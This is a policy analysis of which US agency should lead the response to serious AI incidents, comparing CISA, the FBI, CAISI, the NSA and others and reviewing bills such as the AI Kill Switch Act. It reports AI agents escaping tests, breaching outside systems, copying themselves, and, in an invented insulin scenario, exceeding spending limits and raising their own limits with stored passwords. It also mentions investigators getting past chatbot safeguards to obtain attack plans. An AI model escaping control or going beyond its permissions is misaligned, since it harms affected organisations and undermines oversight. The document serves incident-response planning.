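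The White House could publish the name of the lead agency while keeping the sensitive parts of a plan secret. In 2016, Obama made public the roles of the FBI, Homeland Security and ODNI in responding to cyber incidents without revealing how they would investigate a particular adversary. If Trump's administration has chosen a lead agency for AI incidents, it has not told the companies and local officials who would have to work with that agency.

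## Which agency should lead?

No federal agency is fully equipped to lead the response to a serious AI incident. If the government had to name one in advance, CISA would probably be the best choice, because it is a civilian agency legally responsible for helping victims and coordinating across industries. But it has lost about a third of its staff, and it would have to rely on CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, for much of its knowledge of frontier models. None of the main bills in Congress appears to name an overall lead.

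### Five tests for a lead agency

A good lead agency would need:

- legal powers that are useful in an AI incident, such as the power to demand evidence or order a shutdown;
- enough knowledge of frontier models to judge what one might do next;
- staff who can start work within hours;
- the trust of developers and victims, so that they call early and share what they know;
- acceptability inside the United States, where many people would object to a spy agency or the military taking charge.

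These requirements can conflict. A company is less likely to call early if the agency it calls can also fine or prosecute it. Even a willing company has to know whom to call. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, and Australia's prime minister complained that it told his government only on 10 September, in a message to a general email inbox (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

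The ratings below are rough judgements of each agency's position in late 2026.

| Candidate | Legal powers | Knowledge of frontier models | Staff for a fast response | Trust | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Partial | Limited | Depleted | Fair | High |
| FBI | Strong if a crime is likely | Limited | Strong | Mixed | High for crimes |
| CAISSI | Weak | Strong | Very few | High among developers | High |
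| NSA | Mainly over military and classified networks | Strong on hacking | Strong | Mixed | Low |
| ODNI and the Super Intelligence Force | Weak | Limited | Few | Untested | Doubtful |
| National Cyber Director | Weak | Limited | Very few | Untested | High |
| Treasury | Partial, in finance only | Limited | Some, for finance | High among banks | High |
| Energy and its laboratories | Strong for electricity only | Strong on weapons risks | Mostly researchers | Fair | High |

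### CISA

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the nonprofit that wants AI to become a critical infrastructure sector, made a detailed case for CISA in August. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote its report, told Johnson that CISA had the right statutory mission, already managed eight other sectors and was used to security problems that cross industries. She wanted an agency "already equipped to coordinate across the entire interagency". CISA's experience across sectors would help if one faulty model disrupted banks, hospitals and pipelines on the same day.

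CISA has also run two tabletop exercises on AI, in June and September 2024, in which participants talked through a simulated incident. The FBI, NSA, ODNI, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 paper by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the think tank CNAS.

The main objection to CISA is that it lacks capacity. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) described the agency in June as "in tatters". The administration had cut its staff by a third, forced out nearly all of its senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. Horizon noted that CISA was on its third acting director by then and has had no Senate-confirmed head since Trump returned to office. Nextgov reported that in November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead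 the agency. The Senate does not appear to have confirmed him by early December.

CISA was already short of staff during SolarWinds, well before these cuts. Its defenders could reply that a lead agency mainly coordinates and that other agencies would supply most of the people, but the earlier shortage makes that only partly convincing. Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, expects Democrats to examine the cuts aggressively once they take over both houses in January. Congress could restore the money, but hiring and training experienced responders takes longer than passing a budget.

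CISA's emergency orders bind only federal civilian agencies. In 2024 it gave them two days to disconnect a remote-access product with a serious flaw, but it could not give an AI developer a similar order.

### The FBI

The FBI could start work fastest. It has field offices across the country, it can obtain warrants, and it heard about the Hugging Face breach before OpenAI reportedly noticed anything. Representative Eric Burlison prefers using existing laws, which would in practice favour the FBI.

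But its powers depend on a suspected crime, and the federal hacking law may not cover an agent that nobody told to break in. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has suggested rewriting that law to make developers criminally liable when their agents hack others, Johnson reported.

Hawley's change would give the FBI clear authority over such cases, but it would probably reduce developers' trust. Their engineers would become potential suspects, and company lawyers might advise them to tell the FBI as little as possible in the first hours, when responders most need to know how to stop the agent. The FBI would therefore be a good lead against criminals or spies who use AI, but a weaker one when an agent acts unprompted.

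### CAISSI and the NSA

The government has two main places to put its frontier-model experts, and the choice has caused an argument about whether an intelligence agency should evaluate commercial AI.

CAISSI has become the administration's main body for testing models, according to Johnson. Egan and colleagues wanted the White House to make it the government's "interagency lead for AI risks". In their October letter, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked for it to lead the development of the safety standards they wanted.

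CAISSI is much too small to run an emergency response. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2024 and kept funding at that level the next year. Egan and colleagues thought it needed $59.2 million a year and 100 staff. Their staffing plan included ten cyber experts and ten biology experts, but no dedicated incident responders. CAISSI also relies on developers' consent, so it could not make an uncooperative company hand over its logs.

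Egan and colleagues recommended the centre as the lead in order to improve the government's understanding of AI, and they wanted CISA to run the exercises for responders with technical advice from the centre. They probably did not mean that the centre should direct emergency work.

The NSA has many more people. Horizon describes the NSA's cyber specialists as among the most skilled in government, and the agency's AI Security Center already works with CAISSI on evaluations. Two Senate proposals would enlarge the NSA's role. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill from Senator Mark Warner, would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, so the agency would already be familiar with the model if it later caused harm. An earlier bill from Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly would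 have the NSA build a security framework for sensitive AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Aims to Strengthen US National Security Around AI* (2025).

OpenAI and others argue that model evaluation belongs in a civilian agency instead. OpenAI has an interest here, since it already has an agreement with CAISI and may prefer a familiar partner, but its position is still reasonable. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and in 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that it had collected Americans' telephone records in bulk. A hospital might well hesitate to give such an agency logs full of patient data, and a developer's foreign customers might object too.

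Supporters of the NSA can answer that some tests must be secret, such as those of whether a model could break into military networks, and that testing a model is different from leading a response. Both points are fair, but they support making the NSA a tester and adviser, the role it had during SolarWinds, rather than the lead agency.

Secrecy has already made the government's testing harder to trust. The White House showed a few companies the outline of its framework for reviewing models but did not publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter asking for its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

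### A lead from the White House

Jay Clayton, who heads both ODNI and the Super Intelligence Force, can take a dispute between departments directly to the President. Cantwell and Rounds addressed their October letter to Clayton and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, so they apparently see those two as the people who can get the agencies to work together.

The best argument against having the White House lead comes from the Brennan Center's criticism of the administration's AI policy. The Center warned that influential figures close to Trump, such as the investor David Sacks, could intervene in decisions about AI, and that developers could plead their case directly to the President. Some developers have donated to Trump or his projects. If the White House shut down one company's model during an emergency, competitors and customers might doubt the stated reason.

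Clayton's supporters could reply that the White House took charge of SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline anyway, so it is more honest to plan for that. This argument is good for the most serious incidents but much weaker for smaller ones, which may be very common. Cantwell and Rounds cited revelations that hundreds, and possibly "tens of thousands", of escapes may have gone on for months without OpenAI's staff noticing. A task force of four officials with other full-time jobs could not manage more than a tiny share of those. ODNI also employs analysts rather than teams that repair networks.

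The National Cyber Director, who already helps plan for major cyberattacks, would be a more conventional choice. The Director's office reportedly wrote much of the June executive order on AI. But the office has only a few dozen staff, and some of its AI specialists left in the spring, according to Horizon. It could write the response plan and settle disputes about it, but it could not run the response itself.

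### The Treasury and the Energy Department

The Treasury would be a sensible lead for an AI failure that stayed within finance. It has an office that coordinates the response when banks suffer cyber incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also pressed for faster action on AI risks to infrastructure, including outside banking. The Brennan Center objected that the department knows the threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI across the government. Horizon surveyed the agencies' roles and found little public information about which Treasury offices would do the new work.

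The Energy Department's strength is its 17 national laboratories. Their supercomputers were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, and the three laboratories that design and maintain nuclear weapons also have experts in chemical and biological threats. Cantwell and Rounds want the laboratories to become federal test sites for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would give the department a programme for evaluating advanced AI.

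Most staff at the Department of Energy's laboratories are researchers working on long projects, and outside organisations operate the laboratories for the government. The department has emergency powers over electricity but none over AI developers. Its supporters could point out that it has kept teams of scientists ready to deploy to nuclear emergencies since the 1970s. It could build a similar team for AI, but that would take time and money, and the team would be most useful supporting another agency.

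### Why CISA is slightly ahead

CISA's weaknesses are probably the easiest to fix. CAISI and the national laboratories could lend it experts on frontier models within hours, especially if the agencies had agreed on this beforehand. In that time, the NSA could not acquire a civilian reputation, and CAISI could not build a national network of responders.

This judgement assumes that the government rebuilds CISA. If CISA keeps losing staff, the FBI is more likely to have people available on the first day, despite its problem with intent. Naming CISA as the lead agency would also achieve little if the White House plans to take over every serious incident.

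Companies' willingness to talk to CISA depends partly on Congress. The law that protects them from liability when they share information on cyber threats expires on 11 December 2026, and banks and utilities want it extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The law had already lapsed once, in September 2025, and Egan and colleagues warned then that the legal uncertainty could discourage companies from sharing information about AI threats.

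### What the main proposals would assign

Most proposals concern investigations after an incident or the power to stop a model. None clearly puts one agency in charge of the whole response.

| Proposal | Leadership during an incident | Investigation afterwards | Power to stop a model | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS recommendations, November 2025 | No overall lead; CISA would run exercises | New review board | None | Recommendations only |
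| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | No overall lead, but CISA could give orders | Some powers for CISA | Yes | In a House committee |
| AI as a critical infrastructure sector, August 2026 | CISA, for cyber threats to the AI industry | None | None | Recommendation only |
| Senator Markey's board, September 2026 | None | Yes | None | Introduced; no reported vote |
| Cyber and AI review board, November 2026 | None reported | Yes, judging by its name | None reported | Recently proposed |

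### The kill switch bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would change a response the most. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to maintain the technical ability to suspend accounts, cut off users and shut the system down.

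After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order the company to use those abilities. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

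The bill would therefore settle who decides on a shutdown when agencies disagree, a decision that now belongs to the developer. It would not give CISA any authority over the FBI or other departments, but in practice the agency that could shut down the model would almost certainly become the centre of the response.

Supporters include Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who argued that no current law guarantees that a company can shut down its own system when it malfunctions or escapes control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). An abrupt shutdown could itself do harm, for instance to hospitals that rely on the model. Lieu and Moran's bill partly addresses this by requiring orders to be proportionate, and it asks CISA to consider milder measures when it writes the rules, such as slowing a model or moving users to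 an earlier version. A shutdown order would do nothing about copies that thieves or the agents themselves had put on other servers.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach. It covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a test that partly involved an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) pointed out. Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment". The exclusion may be an accident of timing, since the published draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

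The reporting deadline is also too long for an emergency. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, while the main attack on Hugging Face lasted four days.

The export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic in June, after the government learned of a way around one model's safeguards, had much the same effect as a shutdown order. They barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Roll Call's account suggests that export controls can work as a crude kill switch, but Congress did not design them for this. Lieu and Moran's bill would at least set out when the government could act and how a company could appeal.

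The bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats elected Lieu as their caucus chair on 18 November, and he wants Congress to pass the bill before its session ends. If Congress doesn't, he will be well placed to reintroduce it in January.

### Investigating afterwards

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations in September. The board would examine hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses, and could subpoena witnesses. The President would appoint its five members with the Senate's approval, and no more than three could come from one party. The board would not assign legal blame, which might make companies more willing to cooperate.

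Markey argued that the public cannot depend on companies with "little incentive to disclose their failures". The Hugging Face case somewhat supports his argument. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress that his organisation investigated the breach at OpenAI's invitation, and nondisclosure agreements restrict what its researchers may discuss. Johnson described Markey's proposal as a Democratic bill, so it may do better in the new Congress.

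A bipartisan bill proposed in November would create a separate cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Lawmakers proposed it amid a series of technology outages, so it may be meant to cover accidents like the CrowdStrike outage as well as attacks. They also proposed closer coordination between CISA and technology companies. Because they proposed the bill only weeks before the end of the session, they will probably have to reintroduce it in January.

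Egan and colleagues had recommended a similar body a year earlier. They drew on the record of the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose part-time members completed only three major investigations and could not force companies to give evidence. They wanted full-time members, subpoena power and some protection from liability for companies that cooperate.

All three boards would help the government learn from incidents, but none could help while an AI agent was still breaking into computers. An independent board would be most valuable if the lead agency had performed badly, since that agency would have an interest in how its response was described.

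### Preparing agencies and protecting the industry

CNAS's other recommendations are more useful for the response itself, because they would leave any lead agency with less to work out during a crisis. Egan and colleagues wanted the government to agree on a working definition of an AI incident, covering attacks on AI systems, attacks that use them and dangerous failures. They also wanted it to hold regular exercises with AI companies and plan in advance which legal powers officials would use in particular scenarios. The administration could do most of this without Congress, though CAISI would need more money.

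Making AI a critical infrastructure sector would mainly help AI companies when they are the victims. The designation often brings free security software, help responding to incidents and prompt intelligence about threats. Maksimov and co-author Terrence Kelly propose a sector that would include models, data centres and chips, with CISA leading on cyber threats to all of them. This would clarify who helps a developer whose model weights are stolen, but it would do much less for a delivery firm attacked by a developer's AI agents.

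Matt Hayden, the former homeland security official who predicted a turf war over AI security, expects frontier models to become critical infrastructure eventually, in either a new sector or an existing one. The President could probably create such a sector without legislation, so the midterm elections did not change the proposal's prospects much. There is no sign that Trump has taken it up.

### Other bills in Congress

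Several other bills would give agencies related work without naming a response lead:

- Warner's bill would also have NIST, working with CISA, collect voluntary reports of AI security and safety incidents, and would create an AI Risk Board inside NIST.
- The AI Cyber Defense Act would fund a $100 million CISA pilot to give infrastructure operators free access to frontier models, according to Starks (2026), in *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*.
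- A bipartisan bill from October would give NIST a role in countering distillation by foreign rivals, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.
- The SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined in November, would require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks.
- The FRONTIER Act would set federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for AI developers.

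This Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will then control both houses, but they will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

They also disagree with some of their Republican partners about state laws. The version of the FRONTIER Act that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced would stop states from adding their own requirements for audits and incident reporting. Lieu would reject a federal law that prevented states from going further. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would keep the stronger state laws, but she had not released the text by the end of the month.

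## Would PPD-41's division of the lead work for AI?

PPD-41's division of the lead suits incidents in which people attack others with AI or break into an AI company, because the FBI has an attacker to pursue and CISA has a victim to help. It suits AI control incidents much less well, because the developer is the source of the harm and may be the only organisation that can examine or stop the model. No agency has the job of working with the developer to do that. An AI directive could keep the three existing lead roles, but it would need to add this job and name one agency to coordinate the whole response.

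### What PPD-41 takes for granted

Threat response assumes that investigators are looking for a person or a government, but many AI failures have no such culprit. Brennen (2026) reported in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, slides for NIST's May workshop, that 95 per cent of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. The incidents came from press coverage and predate today's agents, so the share among serious incidents now could be quite different.

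It can also be hard to tell whether there is a culprit. Several American banks cannot tell whether the AI agents that access accounts are rogue or working for customers, according to *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026). The FBI would therefore still be useful at the start of almost any AI incident. Its role would shrink once it had ruled out a human attacker, which is often when the hardest technical work begins.

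PPD-41 also assumes that the organisation at the centre of the incident is a victim. Federal responders respect its wishes and generally let it decide what to tell the public. But a developer whose agents have broken into another company may be a suspect, as well as the main witness and the best source of technical help. The bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced would expose developers to civil and criminal liability for their agents' hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

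Developers already control much of what outsiders learn. Johnson reported in September that they set the scope, terms and timing of the access they give to research groups such as METR. If responders treated the developer as an ordinary victim, the company responsible for the harm could decide how much the public heard about it.

Another assumption is that the affected company's staff, perhaps with outside help, can restore its systems. That was only partly true of Hugging Face, which needed OpenAI to shut the agents down. Even a developer may struggle to work out what its agents have done. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests because the tests produce so much data.

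The government could not easily bring in its own experts to do this work. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that federal hiring and security clearance rules are too slow for a crisis. One promising route, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets agencies borrow staff from other organisations but excludes for-profit companies, where many of the experts work. Agencies can hire people from those companies as consultants, but consultants are not allowed to do work that regular employees already do.

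PPD-41's last assumption, that the harm starts with computers, fails most clearly when people use AI to plan violence. Government Accountability Office investigators obtained detailed plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the chatbots' safeguards, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026). Existing counterterrorism arrangements would cover an attack based on such a plan, but, as with a biological attack, nobody would be responsible for checking the chatbot.

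NIST staff members Raunak and Cihon draw a similar line between attacks on an AI system and harm from its misuse or malfunction. They proposed one workstream to update cybersecurity practice for the first kind of incident, and another to write new recommendations on harm to national security and public safety for the second. The distinction is more useful for writing guidance than for choosing a lead agency, because responders may not know at first which kind of incident they have.

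### What an AI directive would need

A directive would need a trigger that does not depend on damage to computers. The AI Kill Switch Act has one possible model in its "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes as a risky action by a model that its developer did not intend. That would cover a runaway agent, but it would probably leave out a thief who runs a stolen model exactly as it was built to run. A broader trigger could apply when officials have good reason to believe any of the following:

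- a frontier AI system has caused or enabled serious harm, or soon will;
- an AI control incident is under way and the developer cannot show that it has stopped the agents;
- a thief or the general public has gained access to a dangerous capability that safeguards were supposed to block.

A trigger based on what has happened would be better than one based on a list of models. In September the White House's term "covered frontier models" was still so vague that one Axios source summed up its definition as "you know what I mean". Near misses could require a notice to the government without starting a full response.

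PPD-41's severity scale also needs to change. It rates the harm an incident is likely to do, but in an AI incident, whether anyone can still stop the system matters just as much. An agent that has done little damage but copied itself to unknown servers may be more urgent than one that destroyed a database before its developer switched it off. Officials could keep the existing 0 to 5 scale and raise an incident by one level until the developer, or someone else, confirms that the model is under control. This would overrate some incidents in their first hours and lead to some unnecessary meetings.

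The table below sets out one possible division of the work, based on the earlier judgement that CISA is the best available overall lead.

| Line of effort | Main job in an AI incident | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Find out whether a person is behind it and preserve evidence | FBI |
| Asset response | Help victims and warn others at risk | CISA |
| Intelligence support | Look for foreign involvement and further threats | ODNI |
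| Model assessment and containment (new) | Work out what the model can do, find any copies and get them stopped | CAISSI, with staff on loan from the NSA and the national laboratories |
| Overall coordination (new) | Set priorities and take disputes to the White House | CISA, unless the President chooses another agency |

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, describes exercises on a rogue AI in which officials and analysts wanted a way to analyse AI models quickly, trace who owned them and create countermeasures. The new work on the model is close to what they asked for, though they were unsure whether the government should build this capability itself or arrange it with AI companies. CAISSI's small size is an obvious weakness in the division above, so the agencies lending it staff would have to agree beforehand on whom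 to send and what clearances they need.

The developer should help assess and contain the model but stay out of discussions about any criminal case against the company. A directive could ask each frontier developer to keep an engineer on call for the government. It could also have the lead agency, not the developer, decide when federal officials warn other companies. In the October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA already cover much of the developer's own preparation. They advise companies to write a policy that sets out responses to particular scenarios and to automate its enforcement.

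*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends giving a government agency the authority to obtain the information it needs to investigate an incident's cause, including extensive access to the model for testing. Under a presidential directive, the agency could only request that access.

The directive would also need a rule for transferring the lead. If an AI incident turned into an epidemic, HHS should assume overall coordination, and if it turned into a long blackout, the Energy Department should. CAISSI would keep working on the model in either case. The old lead should stay in charge until the new one confirms it is ready, to avoid a repeat of March 2020, when the Covid-19 lead changed hands and HHS and FEMA ended up running parallel structures.

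Finally, the agencies and developers would have to practise. *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), a FedScoop commentary by Kathy Hsu, recommends that joint exercises record how long each decision took and whether responders could reach someone with the authority to make it. In its new cyber strategy, the FBI aims to cut the time between detecting a threat and notifying partners from days to hours, and from hours to minutes. Hsu points out that faster warnings put pressure on the recipients to act just as quickly.

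### An annex, a directive or a statute?

The government could put these arrangements into an annex to the National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP), a separate presidential directive or a law.

| | Annex to the NCIRP | Presidential directive | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopts it | Homeland Security, through CISA | The President | Congress, normally with the President's signature |
| Could it cover harm that leaves computers intact? | Only awkwardly | Yes | Yes |
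| Could it name one overall lead? | Not while PPD-41 divides the role | Yes | Yes |
| Could it compel a developer to act? | No | No | Yes |
| How easily could a later government undo it? | Easily | Easily | With difficulty |

An annex would have the advantage of being in a plan responders already use. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) makes a similar case for China, where a single framework, "One Plan, Three Systems," has covered emergencies since the early 2000s and could also cover AI. The American plan is a weaker base because it covers only cyber incidents and its update is still a draft.

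Of the three, only a statute could give an agency power over a developer, as the Kill Switch Act would. But legislation is slow, and mistakes in it are hard to correct. If that bill became law with its exception for structured testing, only Congress could fix the exception.

A directive is therefore the best first step. The President could sign one without waiting for Congress and revise it after the first exercise. CISA could then write an annex with the working details, and Congress could add any powers that exercises showed were missing.

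### A hypothetical: the insulin orders

This case and its timing are invented. An AI company rents out agents that order medicines for 900 hospitals and pharmacies and pay their wholesalers. At 6 a.m. on a Saturday, the agents wrongly predict an insulin shortage and, though nobody has told them to stockpile, begin buying insulin far beyond their spending limits. The fourth column assumes that the President has signed the directive described above and that the agencies have practised using it.

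| Hour | What happens | Under today's rules | With an AI directive | Does a decision wait on knowing who leads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agents start overbuying; every computer works normally | No federal agency knows | The same | No |
| 2 | A bank calls the Treasury, a wholesaler calls the FBI and a hospital calls HHS | Each agency looks into its own report | All three alert CISA, which connects the reports | **Yes:** who puts the reports together |
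| 3 | The developer still has not noticed | Several agencies may call it, or each may assume that another has | CAISSI calls the engineer on duty | **Yes:** who calls the developer |
| 4 | Banks see a flood of unusual payments | Banks hold the payments they find suspicious | The same | No |
| 5 | The developer finds the fault and offers to suspend the agent for every customer | The Treasury wants it stopped at once, the FBI wants the logs copied first and HHS wants time to warn hospitals | CISA hears all three and makes one request; the developer still decides | **Yes:** what the government asks for |
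| 8 | Reporters ask whether insulin is running out | Agencies issue separate statements or wait for the White House | CISA arranges one statement, and HHS answers questions about medicines | **Yes:** who speaks |
| 10 | Some agents, still running, use stored passwords to raise their own limits | PPD-41 probably applies now, and the FBI, CISA and ODNI take formal roles if officials judge the incident significant | The three agencies are already in those roles | **Partly:** whether the formal roles begin |
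| 16 | Pharmacies in two states run out of insulin | The White House has to decide whether HHS should take over | The lead passes to HHS, and CAISSI keeps working on the agents | **Yes:** who runs the relief effort |

HSPD-5 currently makes the Secretary of Homeland Security the default leader early on. In this case, that default does not help in the hours when it would matter most, because nobody has told the Secretary's department about the problem.

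The directive would make the largest difference between hours 2 and 5, while the agents are still spending. Most of that advantage would disappear if the White House moved even faster than it did after the Colonial Pipeline attack and chose a lead by hour 3. The directive would also achieve little if nobody at CISA answered the phone on a Saturday.

It could even slow the decision to suspend an agent. At hour 5, a developer acting alone might suspend its agent immediately, but one that expected a federal request might wait for CISA to hear from three agencies. The directive should therefore state that a company never needs permission to stop its own system. Military systems would need a separate rule because NSPM-11 requires approval.

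### What exercises have tested

The first of CISA's two AI exercises, on 13 June 2024, lasted four hours and involved more than 50 experts, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). The exercise was held at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, and CISA did not disclose what incident it simulated, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

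Both exercises focused on information sharing and company responses. In the second, AI companies and infrastructure operators tested a draft playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The first scenario was a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system, so PPD-41 would have determined the lead agencies. CISA does not appear to have published any findings about who should lead when PPD-41 does not determine this.

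RAND's rogue AI exercises came closer to a control incident. RAND ran the same two-hour scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with a total of 50 players. The players acted as the cabinet-level committee of the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the National Security Adviser.

In the scenario, the participants first had to respond to a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories.

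Players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war and call for an assertive response. If a rogue AI had launched the attack, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could easily do both, so they wanted much faster ways to identify the source.

Players in all four runs also doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown of the affected machines. They wanted to know which systems to disconnect first and how to work with the companies that made them. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as widely as in the scenario. They wanted a detailed plan ready before a crisis and said the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one.

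These findings are useful for deciding what a plan should contain, but they are weak evidence about who should lead. The facilitator, playing the National Security Adviser, called the meeting, so the White House was in charge from the start and nobody had to work out which agency should take over. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials. The rest were analysts, and the third run had only one player with government experience. RAND also ran the exercises a year before the escapes of summer 2026, and those escapes may have changed how officials would respond.

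RAND has since tested a case in which the harm is not digital. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus led to a pandemic. The study is part of a larger programme. According to Girven, who worked on both, the team ran 52 exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios.

Other organisations have simulated different situations. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in which participants played federal departments and had only ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company. In a July 2026 war game, members of the House weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*).

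None of these exercises appears to have compared responses with and without a lead agency named in advance. Organizers could test this cheaply by giving two similar groups the same scenario, designating a lead in only one of them, and timing how long each took to reach the developer, agree on a request and warn the public. A few runs would not settle whether naming a lead in advance helps, but they would be better evidence than a hypothetical case about insulin.

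### Would it be better to wait?

One reason to wait is that an early choice may be wrong. In the RAND exercises, players wanted incompatible responses to the same attack depending on its cause, so a President who waited a day might pick a much more suitable agency.

But someone still has to coordinate the work on that first day, and some of it doesn't depend on the cause. Smith and colleagues list steps that players considered worth taking whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. An agency named in advance could start on these while others looked for the source. A poor choice of agency would do limited damage if the directive made it the lead for only the first three days, unless the President extended the role.

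Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" international agreements on AI because leaders have little time in a crisis and should not have to negotiate from scratch. The same reasoning applies to departments that have to agree on who calls a developer.

A more practical objection is that the White House might ignore the plan, as it did when it made the Department of Energy the lead agency for the Colonial Pipeline response. *Train as you fight* (2026), a CyberScoop commentary by Ian West and Keith Gologorsky, argues that response plans are not enough and that agencies need realistic, military-style exercises to find their weaknesses.

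Practice would help the agencies' staff, but it could not stop a President from choosing a different lead. A directive could at least require the White House to tell agencies and developers promptly when it replaces the planned lead. Then, even if the President overrode the plan, everyone would know who the lead was until the announcement.

A directive cannot create powers that no agency has, and this is the hardest objection to answer. If a developer refused to suspend a dangerous model, CISA could repeat its request but could not order the suspension, even if the directive clearly named CISA as the lead. Neither FBI warrants nor export controls would be a dependable substitute for that authority.

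This justifies passing a statute as well, but it doesn't justify delaying the directive. In the insulin case, the developer was willing to act as soon as it understood the problem, and the delay came from connecting reports, finding the right engineer and agreeing on what to ask. A directive could shorten each of these steps without new powers. It would be much less useful against a developer that refused to cooperate, or against copies of a model that nobody could find.
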